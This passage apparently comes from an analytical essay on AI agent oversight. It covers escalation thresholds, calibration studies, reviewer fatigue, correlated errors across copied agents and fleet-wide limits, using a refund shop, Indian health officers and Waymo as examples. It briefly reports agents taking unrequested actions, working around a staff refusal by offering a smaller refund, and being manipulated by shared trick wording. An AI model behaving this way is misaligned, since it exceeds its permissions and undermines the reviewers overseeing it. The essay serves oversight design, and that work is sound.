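The formula can test the limits in the refund agent's table, where every return worth over $100 needs approval. If the agent gets only one return in 200 wrong, a review of a $101 refund costs $4 and prevents an expected loss of about 50 cents. Reviews wouldn't pay for themselves until refunds reached $800. A limit of $100 could still make sense while the shop doesn't know the agent's error rate, or as protection against a fault that suddenly raises it.

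The last row of the table is the customer who got an electric shock. No agent can tell a 1 in 12,500 chance of a serious mistake from a 1 in 1,000 chance, so asking it for an estimate would be pointless. The shop already lists injury as a reason to hand over a case, and it should define injury broadly enough to include a jolt, a burning smell or a trip to the doctor. A second model could check every customer message for these signs, and software could lock the refund if it found one. Some false alarms at $4 each would cost little compared with one missed injury.

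C, the cost of a review, should also include the cost of delay. If waiting overnight for an answer costs the shop an average of $6 in lost business, the total cost of a review is $10 and the threshold for a $200 loss rises to 5 per cent. The agent can notify a staff member, work on other orders while it waits, and resume this one after approval.

The simple formula assumes that the human is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds the reviewer's reliability. If the staff member who takes over is right 95 per cent of the time, escalating a $200 case costs $4 plus a 5 per cent chance of losing $200, or $14 on average. The agent should then escalate only if its own chance of error is above 7 per cent. The agent should escalate less often when the reviewer is less reliable, even if escalating feels more cautious.

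When an agent is likely to fail at a case, a human may not be able to rescue it either. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a simulated household. They replayed each run to the same point and from there tried carrying on, handing over to an expert, and giving up. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70 per cent, handing over was the best choice 46 per cent of the time and giving up 48 per cent. The risk score couldn't distinguish the cases the agent should hand over from those it should give up on.

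They then trained a controller to predict whether a handover would help. On 300 new tasks, it handed over less often than a controller that reacted to the risk of failure (35 per cent of the time against 48), and more of its tasks succeeded (45 per cent against 37). These handovers went to a stronger AI model, not a person, and the gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. But whether a handover would help matters in the shop too. If a customer has thrown away a lamp that supposedly arrived broken, a staff member has no more evidence than the agent does, so asking the customer for a photo would probably be more useful than asking a colleague for an opinion.

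### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The formula needs p, the agent's confidence, to be well calibrated. A well-calibrated agent is right in about 90 per cent of the cases where it reports 90 per cent confidence.

At a threshold of 98 per cent, small errors in confidence matter a great deal. An agent that overrates its accuracy by five percentage points won't escalate until its true accuracy falls below 93 per cent. It will pay a $200 refund with a 7 per cent chance of being wrong, accepting an expected loss of $14 to avoid a $4 review. An agent that underrates its accuracy by five points never reports more than 95 per cent, so it escalates every refund, including those it is certain to get right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

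An agent's confidence also needs to drop on the particular cases it gets wrong, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a system can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its average accuracy every time. For example, a refund agent that is right on 99 per cent of orders could report 99 per cent confidence for each one. If the shop's threshold for escalation were between 97 and 99 per cent, this agent would never escalate an order, even though it would get one in 100 wrong. An agent that was right on 97 per cent of orders and reported that figure each time would escalate all of them.

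Large errors can also cancel out in an average. GPT-5-mini, one of the models DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, estimated its accuracy at 80 per cent on average, close to the true figure of 78. But its estimates were 38 points too low on some loan decisions and 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

### What recent models know about their limits

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then either act on the prediction or escalate the case. They also told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that type of case. GPT-5-mini didn't escalate half its cases until the stated accuracy fell to about 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company, did so at 91 per cent. A business that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano could overwhelm its staff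 with escalated cases without changing its rules.

When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the models had to estimate their own accuracy, and they were overconfident in 66 per cent of the combinations of model and type of case. Telling a model how bad a mistake would be, and letting it reason at length, improved its choices. Training one model to weigh the consequences step by step made its choices almost perfect. But the training had not taught it to estimate its own chance of error, so without the accuracy figure it made one up, and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

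Most of those models were small. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested larger ones on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent had finished, another copy of the same model read the result and estimated the chance that it worked:

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
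| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Doubts that arose during the work weren't much better at signalling failure. Claude's confidence fell in 97 per cent of its runs, and on average it fell somewhat more in the successful runs than in the failures. Telling the reviewing copy to hunt for bugs, instead of asking it whether the code was correct, cut the share of failed tasks that got a confident estimate from 72 to 45 per cent. With GPT, though, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work alike, so the two were no easier to tell apart. It may have made them easier to tell apart with the other two models, but 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

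These tasks are much harder than a routine refund, and all three models now have successors. More recently, the testing firm Artificial Analysis has asked models factual questions and let them decline to answer. It measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, as a share of the questions it didn't get right. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) later put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent.

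Suppose a model failed to get 40 questions right. If 59 per cent of those failures were wrong answers, it would have answered about 24 questions wrongly and admitted ignorance on the other 16. At 4 per cent, it would have given only one or two wrong answers. So models can learn to hold back, but more capable models don't automatically do so. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher overall score than Gemini 4 Carbon but guesses more than five times as often.

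Recalling a fact differs from judging a refund, so a model that declines trivia questions might still approve a suspicious return. An agent can also look up an order it isn't sure about. A more worrying finding for agents is Anthropic's September 2026 report that its models had tended to disregard or misread signs that they were acting on real systems.

The second premise therefore holds for some models on some tasks, and a company can't assume it for a new model or task. The published scores for Indian officers don't measure how well they recognise their limits. An agent is easier to test than an officer, because a shop can run it on thousands of old orders and compare its confidence with what happened. The shop should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

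### When two permitted cases interact

Comorbidity is the hardest test of an agent's judgement, because each condition can look routine on its own. The same problem can arise in a shop. Suppose a customer buys a $100 vacuum cleaner with a missing hose, and a staff member approves a credit of $40 a month until the hose arrives, for up to three months. In the third week the customer returns the cleaner. The agent is allowed to refund $100 without approval, so it does. It is also allowed to pay the credit until the hose arrives, and because the hose will no longer be sent, it pays all three months. The shop has then paid out $220 over a $100 vacuum cleaner, although no rule was broken.

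The agent's record on each task is a poor guide to how it will handle this combination. It might get 1 per cent of returns and 1 per cent of credits wrong, both below the 2 per cent threshold. If the tasks were independent, it would make a mistake on at least one of them about 2 per cent of the time. But the tasks interact, so it gets this combination wrong every time.

A rule for choosing between permissions doesn't solve this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a permission system that applies the strictest matching rule, as the refund agent's table does. That works if one rule allows an action and another forbids it. But two rules match the vacuum cleaner case and both allow a payment, so the strictest one allows it too.

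Writing down every combination is a big job. India's 12 service packages make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. These counts are too low because they leave out combinations within a package, including the most common one, hypertension with diabetes. The Indian documents cover particular combinations and leave the rest to the officer.

A shop could send every combination to a human, or only the pairs it knows to be dangerous. Suppose 100 returns have two complications each, and ten of them would lead to a $200 mistake. If staff catch every mistake they see:

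- a blanket rule costs 100 reviews, or $400;
- a list that covers nine of the ten dangerous cases costs $36 in reviews and $200 for the one it misses, or $236;
- a list that covers eight costs $32 in reviews and $400 in losses, or $432.

The list is cheaper only if it misses at most one of the ten, and that assumes it never flags a harmless case. Larger losses favour the blanket rule more strongly. The balance is different in an Indian village, where a blanket rule would make many older patients travel to doctors who may have no time for them.

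A list of safe pairs is probably the best compromise for an agent. Every pair goes to staff at first, and those that repeatedly prove harmless move onto the list. A new pair then costs $4 instead of going through unchecked. This suits software better than a village clinic, since the shop can search its records for pairs that have occurred hundreds of times. Once staff have seen the vacuum cleaner case, they can also fix it directly with a rule that any refund ends the credits on the same item.

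### Reviewers who approve by habit

All these rules send cases to a person, so they depend on the third premise. The evidence on people who supervise agents is discouraging.

Yan asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. In another, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant for approval. The last group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

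People who were asked to approve every action accepted 40 per cent of the seven unrequested ones, and those with the AI filter accepted 46 per cent. The group with standing rules did worst, accepting 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they saw. They had set 81 per cent of their rules to "ask", so they had mostly postponed the decisions and then approved the actions when asked.

Fatigue alone doesn't explain this, because the group with standing rules saw only 11 requests on average, against 18 for the group that checked every action. The two groups aren't fully comparable, though, because Yan added people to the standing-rules group after the random assignment, and its members saw unrequested actions only where they had chosen "ask". Some approvals also weren't mistakes. Nearly everybody let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad it did. It is harder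 to explain why 12 of the 34 people who checked every action let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

The formula can include the share of wrong refunds that a staff member catches. A $4 review of a $200 refund pays for itself once the chance of error reaches 2 per cent if the staff member catches every wrong refund, 3.3 per cent if they catch 60 per cent of them, and 6 per cent if they catch a third.

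The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. Two minutes of a simulated day can't show that kind of change. It matters for any scheme that gives an agent more freedom when people keep agreeing with it. Utah's trials of AI prescribing expand the AI's authority based partly on how often doctors agree with it, and a doctor who approves out of habit would produce a high agreement rate even if the AI made mistakes.

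Some users stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, for example showing a command but not what it would do to the files.

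*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking permission for each action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that reviewers can gradually lose the skills they need, and that the decline may go unnoticed until they miss something.

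More requests can therefore make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 50 requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When software sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 39 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 72 per cent, 22 per cent got through, even though some dangerous actions skipped review. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it, so the exact optimum means little. But if attention falls at all steeply, each unnecessary request costs more than $4, because it also makes the reviewer less reliable on later requests.

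An Indian community health officer who phones about too many colds has the same effect on the doctor. But an agent doesn't get tired of asking, as an officer does, so the shop has to limit its requests. The next section covers how many reviewers the shop needs when many copies of the agent run at once.

### Keeping reviewers alert

The simplest remedy is to send people fewer requests and make each one easier to judge. The Singapore Consensus suggests that people review a whole plan before the agent starts and that agents flag irreversible actions. For a refund, the request should show whether the shop could get the money back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a human check is meaningful only if the person can independently see what is going on. A staff member who reads only the agent's summary of a return can't notice what the agent left out, so the request should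 link to the customer's own words.

Another model can handle some of the cases that would otherwise go to a person. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes an action to a larger one when its uncertainty is high. If each use of the larger model costs 10 cents, it is worth consulting about a $200 refund once the chance of error reaches 0.05 per cent, far below the level that justifies asking a person. But both models may miss the same errors, and the larger one shouldn't approve anything that the shop reserves for its staff.

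Neither measure finds the mistakes that the agent never escalates. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a system where one AI model screens work before another reviews it, points out that an error the screen lets through never reaches the reviewer. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds, gets 100 wrong and escalates 80 of those. The other 20 never appear in the approval queue, so staff have to check a sample of the refunds that the agent paid alone. A random sample of 500 would contain only about one of the 20. The shop would do better to sample large refunds and unusual combinations more heavily, and to include a few ordinary refunds in case there are errors where nobody expected them.

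A second reviewer helps most when the two people work separately. If each catches 60 per cent of wrong refunds and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent. If the second person can see that a colleague has already approved the refund, they may well just agree. The bug hunt that Kaddour and colleagues tried on AI reviewers suggests asking the second person to find a reason to refuse. Adding a second review roughly doubles the cost, so it makes sense only for large or irreversible payments.

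The shop can also plant errors by adding invented requests to the queue that staff should refuse, with software that stops any money from leaving if somebody approves one. If staff approve 40 of 100, they catch about 60 per cent, and the shop can put that figure into the formula. The shop still needs the samples to estimate how common real mistakes are. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Searches found no study that tested planted errors or second reviewers on people who approve agents' actions, so the case for both rests on reasoning rather than results.

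An agent may work around a refusal, even one from an alert reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. If a staff member refuses a $180 refund, the agent might offer the customer $100 instead, which is within its own limit. The software should therefore treat a refusal like suspected fraud and lock refunds on the order until a person unlocks them.

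## What changes when an agent is copied and run at scale

India's village centres need tens of thousands of officers, each a different person, but a company that wants ten thousand refund agents can run the same software ten thousand times. An agent's fleet is all the copies of it running at the same time. The fourth premise, that an AI agent resembles the provider, has to hold for the fleet as well as for a single copy, since hardly anyone would license an agent to run it once.

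### What a personal licence takes for granted

A licence for a person leaves a good deal unstated. It assumes that:

- there is one holder, who can't be in two clinics at once;
- the holder works limited hours, so a bad practitioner can harm only so many people;
- colleagues mostly make different mistakes, so a patient can get a second opinion;
- the holder changes slowly, so an officer who was competent in March is almost certainly competent in April;
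- the holder is afraid of losing the licence.

A fleet of copied agents has no single licence holder. If a regulator suspends one copy, the next customer gets an identical one, so the licence has to cover a version of the agent and the suspension has to stop every copy of it. Working hours don't limit a fleet's caseload. A community health officer who sees 40 patients a day (a figure chosen for illustration) sees about 10,000 in a working year. A fleet could handle that many in a morning, so its licence would have to state a maximum number of cases, which a nurse's licence doesn't need to do.

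Officers also become more careful when a colleague is suspended, because they fear losing their own licences. Suspending one version of an agent, however, does not improve the next version unless somebody finds the fault and removes it.

### Why it matters if mistakes come together

Suppose the shop's refund fleet makes 10,000 decisions a day and, on average, gets 1 per cent of them wrong. The shop should expect 100 mistakes a day whether or not the mistakes are related, but the number will vary much more from day to day if they are.

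Let N be the number of decisions, p the chance that each is wrong, and r the correlation between mistakes on any two of them. If r is 0, a mistake on one decision says nothing about the other. If r is 1, the decisions are all right or all wrong together. The variance of the number of mistakes is

Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If mistakes are independent, the part in square brackets is 1, so the variance is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 10, so there will be between 70 and 130 mistakes on nearly every day. If r is 0.1, the part in square brackets is about 1,001, the variance is about 99,000 and the standard deviation is about 315.

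| Correlation (r) | Expected mistakes | Standard deviation | Independent decisions that would be equally informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 33 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 | 1 |

The number of mistakes can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 means that most days are good and a few are very bad. A fleet that made no mistakes for ten days and 1,100 on the eleventh would fit these figures. The shop might not mind much, because 1,100 wrong refunds cost about the same in one day as over eleven, but a hospital would, because it may be able to take 100 extra patients a day and still not have room for 1,100 at once.

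The last column, N divided by the part in square brackets, matters for trials. A regulator who watches 10,000 decisions with a correlation of 0.1 learns only about as much about the error rate as from ten independent decisions.

Copying alone doesn't make r high. If 10,000 customers have unrelated problems, a mistake on one case doesn't help much to predict a mistake on the next, even though the same agent handles both. The correlation comes from what the cases share, such as an update that makes every copy worse or a batch of faulty lamps that causes a thousand similar returns in a morning. Human staff would get the same returns, but some employees would probably handle them correctly.

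### How similar the mistakes are

Researchers usually study the effects of copying by giving many copies or models the same questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to know exactly. The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically cut the error by only 1.7 per cent, compared with at least 74 per cent if the errors had been independent and had no consistent bias. When the copies debated, their answers moved much closer together, but their shared error stayed the same.

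Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found a similar result with yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a computer program was correct. The median correlation between the tendencies behind the votes was 1.00 for repeated answers from one model and about 0.6 for models from different families.

These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they come from copies that all answered the same question, whereas a fleet's copies serve different customers. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the copies' remaining errors were unrelated once they controlled for the question. The value of r for a refund fleet could therefore be close to zero on an ordinary day. It would approach the published figures only if nearly all the cases were alike, so the 0.1 in the worked example is an illustration.

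The figures do apply directly to a popular safeguard, which is to have a second AI check the first. A second copy of the same model adds very little. Another company's model is better, but still far from independent:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The nine were worth about two independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.
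- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, while the best single model scored about 90.
- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had more closely related errors than different models did on average, so retraining the same model isn't a good way to get variety.

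People share mistakes too, but Kohli estimates that panels of human judges were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by now-outdated models from three companies and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A new generation of agents could therefore make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could be harder for another agent to catch.

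*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the worry about shared algorithms to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan on "algorithmic monoculture". They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm that uses it and still leave society worse off, because the firms all fail together. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues measured how often separate systems with shared components reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected from random rankings. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, but the others lost the chance that another firm would judge them differently. Patients misjudged at one clinic can likewise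 lose the chance of a different opinion elsewhere if every clinic uses the same agent.

Raghavan later challenged these measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which found that the apparent similarity between models can shrink or disappear after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Models may fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. But the adjustment can also hide real similarity, since a group of very similar models makes their shared blind spots look like hard questions. For a licensing decision, the best comparison is with the people who would otherwise do the work, because a case that would also fool every officer is not a reason to avoid using copies.

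### More cases than anyone can review

Suppose a fleet handles a million cases a day and escalates 3 per cent of them to people. At five minutes each, those 30,000 cases take 2,500 hours to review, which requires more than 300 people working eight hours without a break. If the refund shop escalates 3 per cent of 10,000 returns and each takes ten minutes, it needs only 50 hours of review, or about seven people.

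On paper, India's norms keep the ratio at about three officers to each doctor however large the system grows. The officers' hours also limit the doctor's load, because three officers who each see 40 patients a day can refer at most 120. By contrast, each of the 300 or so reviewers covers about 3,200 of the fleet's cases. A company can double the number of copies in minutes, but hiring and training another 300 reviewers could take months.

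The company could make its staffing look adequate by shortening the reviews. If each review took 75 seconds, the length of the average conversation on India's teleconsultation platform, the same 30,000 cases would take only 625 hours. Tired reviewers would gradually shorten their reviews anyway.

Staffing for the average day isn't enough, because escalations can cluster, as mistakes do. If escalations were independent, the daily total would stay within a few hundred of the average of 30,000. With a correlation of only 0.01 between them, the standard deviation would be about 17,000, and a day one standard deviation above average would need another 1,400 hours of review.

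This has already happened to Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area that day. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though not all at dark lights. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

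The cars detected their own uncertainty and requested help, as the second premise requires, but the third premise failed because there weren't enough people to answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had set its confirmation rules early on "out of an abundance of caution" and was now adapting them to its current scale. The rules had made each car safer, but they made the fleet as a whole hazardous. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems.

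### Small actions that add up

A limit on each action does not cap total exposure. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tested fleets in which every agent obeyed its own limit. With ten agents, total exposure stayed within the loss the owner could tolerate. It reached 2.4 times that amount with 50 agents and 48 times with 1,000.

In these tests, a shared budget kept exposure at about half the tolerated amount however many agents there were. Each agent has to reserve money from a common ledger before it acts, so two copies can't both spend the last $100. A circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once losses reach a set level, worked less well. It overshot slightly with instant information, and when the information arrived late, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerated amount before the fleet stopped.

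Suppose the shop's 10,000 daily refunds average $50, for a total of $500,000 a day, or about $21,000 an hour. Somebody posts instructions online for getting a refund on a box of scrap, and 3,000 people claim $90 each. Every claim is below the $100 limit and has a valid warehouse scan, so no refund breaks a rule, but the shop loses $270,000. A $50,000 ceiling on total refunds in any hour would slow the loss and alert the staff early. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends such a rolling ceiling, monitored across all the agents that share a model or a payment system.

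The ceiling makes honest customers wait once the hour's money runs out, and a malicious customer could use up that money on purpose.

A community health officer who gives antibiotics slightly too readily affects a few patients a week. If copies of an AI agent saw a million patients a day and prescribed antibiotics in 25 per cent of cases instead of 20, they would prescribe 50,000 extra courses a day. A doctor who reviewed any one of those prescriptions might find it reasonable, so only somebody who counted them would see the problem.

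### When the licence holder changes overnight

A software update can change thousands of copies of an agent in the same way overnight, whereas officers' habits change over years and never all at once. The company using the agent may not have chosen the update, because the developer of the underlying model can change it for every customer at the same time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the example of AI that sorts patients by urgency, where an update could make every copy's confidence less reliable. Each copy would then escalate the wrong cases.

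If an update raises the refund agent's error rate from 1 to 3 per cent and the shop takes two days to notice, the fleet makes 400 extra mistakes. If the error rate of an officer who sees 40 patients a day rose by the same amount, the officer would make one or two extra mistakes over the same two days.

Shajari argues that an agent shouldn't keep its authority after the system changes merely because its name and login are the same. This is a strong argument for attaching the licence to a version.

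Relicensing every small repair would be too slow, so a practical compromise is to release updates in stages. The shop could send 5 per cent of returns, or 500 a day, to the new version and have staff check them all. They should find about five mistakes if the update is as good as the old version and about 15 if the error rate has tripled. Halting the release at 11 mistakes would stop the bad update almost nine times in ten and a good one only about 1 per cent of the time. The 500 reviews would cost $2,000 at $4 each, while releasing the bad update to everyone would cost about $10,000 a day in wrong refunds. But a day of checks would probably miss a fault that affects one return in 10,000.

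Copies share weaknesses as widely as they share updates. A patient who talks one officer into giving unnecessary tablets has to start again with the next, who may be harder to persuade. Wording that gets an undeserved refund from one copy of an agent will probably work on the others. Because language models vary their answers, a trick may work only one time in 20, but someone who can make 14 separate attempts still has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts may look unrelated unless the copies share a record of them.

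### What only copies allow

The similarity of copies also makes an agent easier to test than the members of any profession. To compare officers fairly, researchers in Chhattisgarh needed interviewers to act out the same ten patients repeatedly. The shop can run two versions of its agent on the same 10,000 past orders overnight. If their decisions differ on 200 orders, staff need to read only those 200 to see which version is better, although this won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

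If a health service found that its agent had been giving diclofenac to patients with kidney disease, it could search a complete log for every such prescription and contact the patients. If officers had made the same mistake, it would have to rely on thousands of separate records and memories.

The service could also correct every copy that afternoon. India's health ministry would have to send its officers a notice or wait for their yearly training, and some would miss or forget the correction. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo introduced a way to mark a blacked-out area, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for help.

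Shared mistakes are also easier to notice. A thousand identical wrong refunds in one day will show up in the accounts, but a hundred unrelated ones every day might never show up. If the fleet also makes fewer mistakes on average than people would, it could be safer overall, even if many copies sometimes fail at once. For that, the company has to look for mistakes and act on what it finds, because a shared fault that nobody notices harms people every day.

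### What it costs to stop

A regulator can suspend an officer without closing the health system, because the neighbouring centres stay open. Suspending a fleet of AI agents stops the whole service. Waymo's passengers could presumably find another way home, but patients who rely on an AI service for their tablets might have nobody else. If that service handles a million patients a day and has enough staff to review 30,000 cases, they can't take over the rest.

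Suppose a fault in the service harms one patient in 10,000, or 100 a day. If one in 5,000 would be harmed by going without their tablets, stopping the service would harm 200 a day, so it would be better to leave the faulty agent running while somebody repaired it. If the fault affects only the 50,000 patients with kidney disease, it could be better still to pause the service just for them. That would harm about ten a day, and staff could see the most urgent cases first.

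Until this year, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a driverless-car company's permit, an all-or-nothing penalty that proved awkward to use. In August 2023, cars from the company Cruise froze at intersections and blocked emergency crews. The DMV agreed a voluntary 50 per cent cut in Cruise's fleet instead of taking the company off the road, according to the California State Assembly. In October a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked the permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash.

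The California DMV can now restrict the size of a company's autonomous fleet, its locations, its speed and the weather it may drive in (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local emergency officials can order the cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. A regulator with these options is more likely to act early, because a mistaken restriction does less damage than a mistaken shutdown.

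Companies can make a shutdown less disruptive by keeping the previous version ready to run. This works if an update caused the problem, but not if both versions have the same weakness. Companies can also keep enough trained people to handle the most urgent cases. That reduces the savings from using the agent, so a company may not do it unless the licence requires it.

### Limits for the whole fleet

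*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) offers a useful starting point for licensing a fleet. Its framework helps an organisation decide whether to deploy an agent and with what authority. The organisation writes an "operating envelope" listing the actions the agent may and may not take, the approvals it needs, the accounts it can use, its limits, and the conditions for escalating a case or revoking its authority.

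The decision to authorise the agent covers the envelope as a whole, including simultaneous actions, the order of actions and the total exposure. Before approving $100 refunds, the shop would therefore have to ask whether it could afford 10,000 of them in one day, and whether the money would come out of the account that pays its suppliers. Cuneo and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent mustn't invest money that the customer needs for a bill they have approved.

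A change in the model, the tools or the scale of use triggers a reassessment of whatever it affects. If the shop's volume doubled before Christmas, it would have to check the fleet again even if the software hadn't changed. The organisation can narrow or suspend the agent's authority immediately, but expanding it takes a new decision. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the framework with an imaginary bank and haven't tested it in a real one. The framework also leaves each organisation to choose its own numbers.

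For the refund shop, the limits might look like this, with figures chosen only for illustration:

| Limit | Setting for the refund fleet | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | $50,000 in refunds in any hour across all copies, reserved before payment | Honest customers wait when the money runs out |
| Volume | The copies take no new returns while staff have more than a day's escalated cases waiting | The service slows down when demand is highest |
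| Staged release | An update handles 5% of returns, then 25%, then all of them | Rare faults get through |
| Relicensing | A new model, a new tool or a doubling of volume means new tests on past orders | Urgent repairs take longer |
| Automatic suspension | If escalations double within an hour, refunds over $40 wait; if they triple, all refunds wait | A busy sale can set it off |

The automatic suspension makes refunds wait instead of sending them to staff. A rule that required more approvals whenever escalations rose would overwhelm the reviewers, as the requests from the cars did in San Francisco. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect. Holding a refund for three hours barely inconveniences the customer and gives staff time to cancel it. Delaying treatment for a patient who needs it immediately would be much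 harder to justify.

A shop can limit only its own fleet, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now support services in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect all of these at once. If a model update made the agents of 500 shops careless on the same afternoon, each shop might stay below its own ceiling and notice only a bad day. The model's developer is better placed to spot the pattern. It could release updates to a small share of its customers first, and a regulator could require it to do so and report the results.
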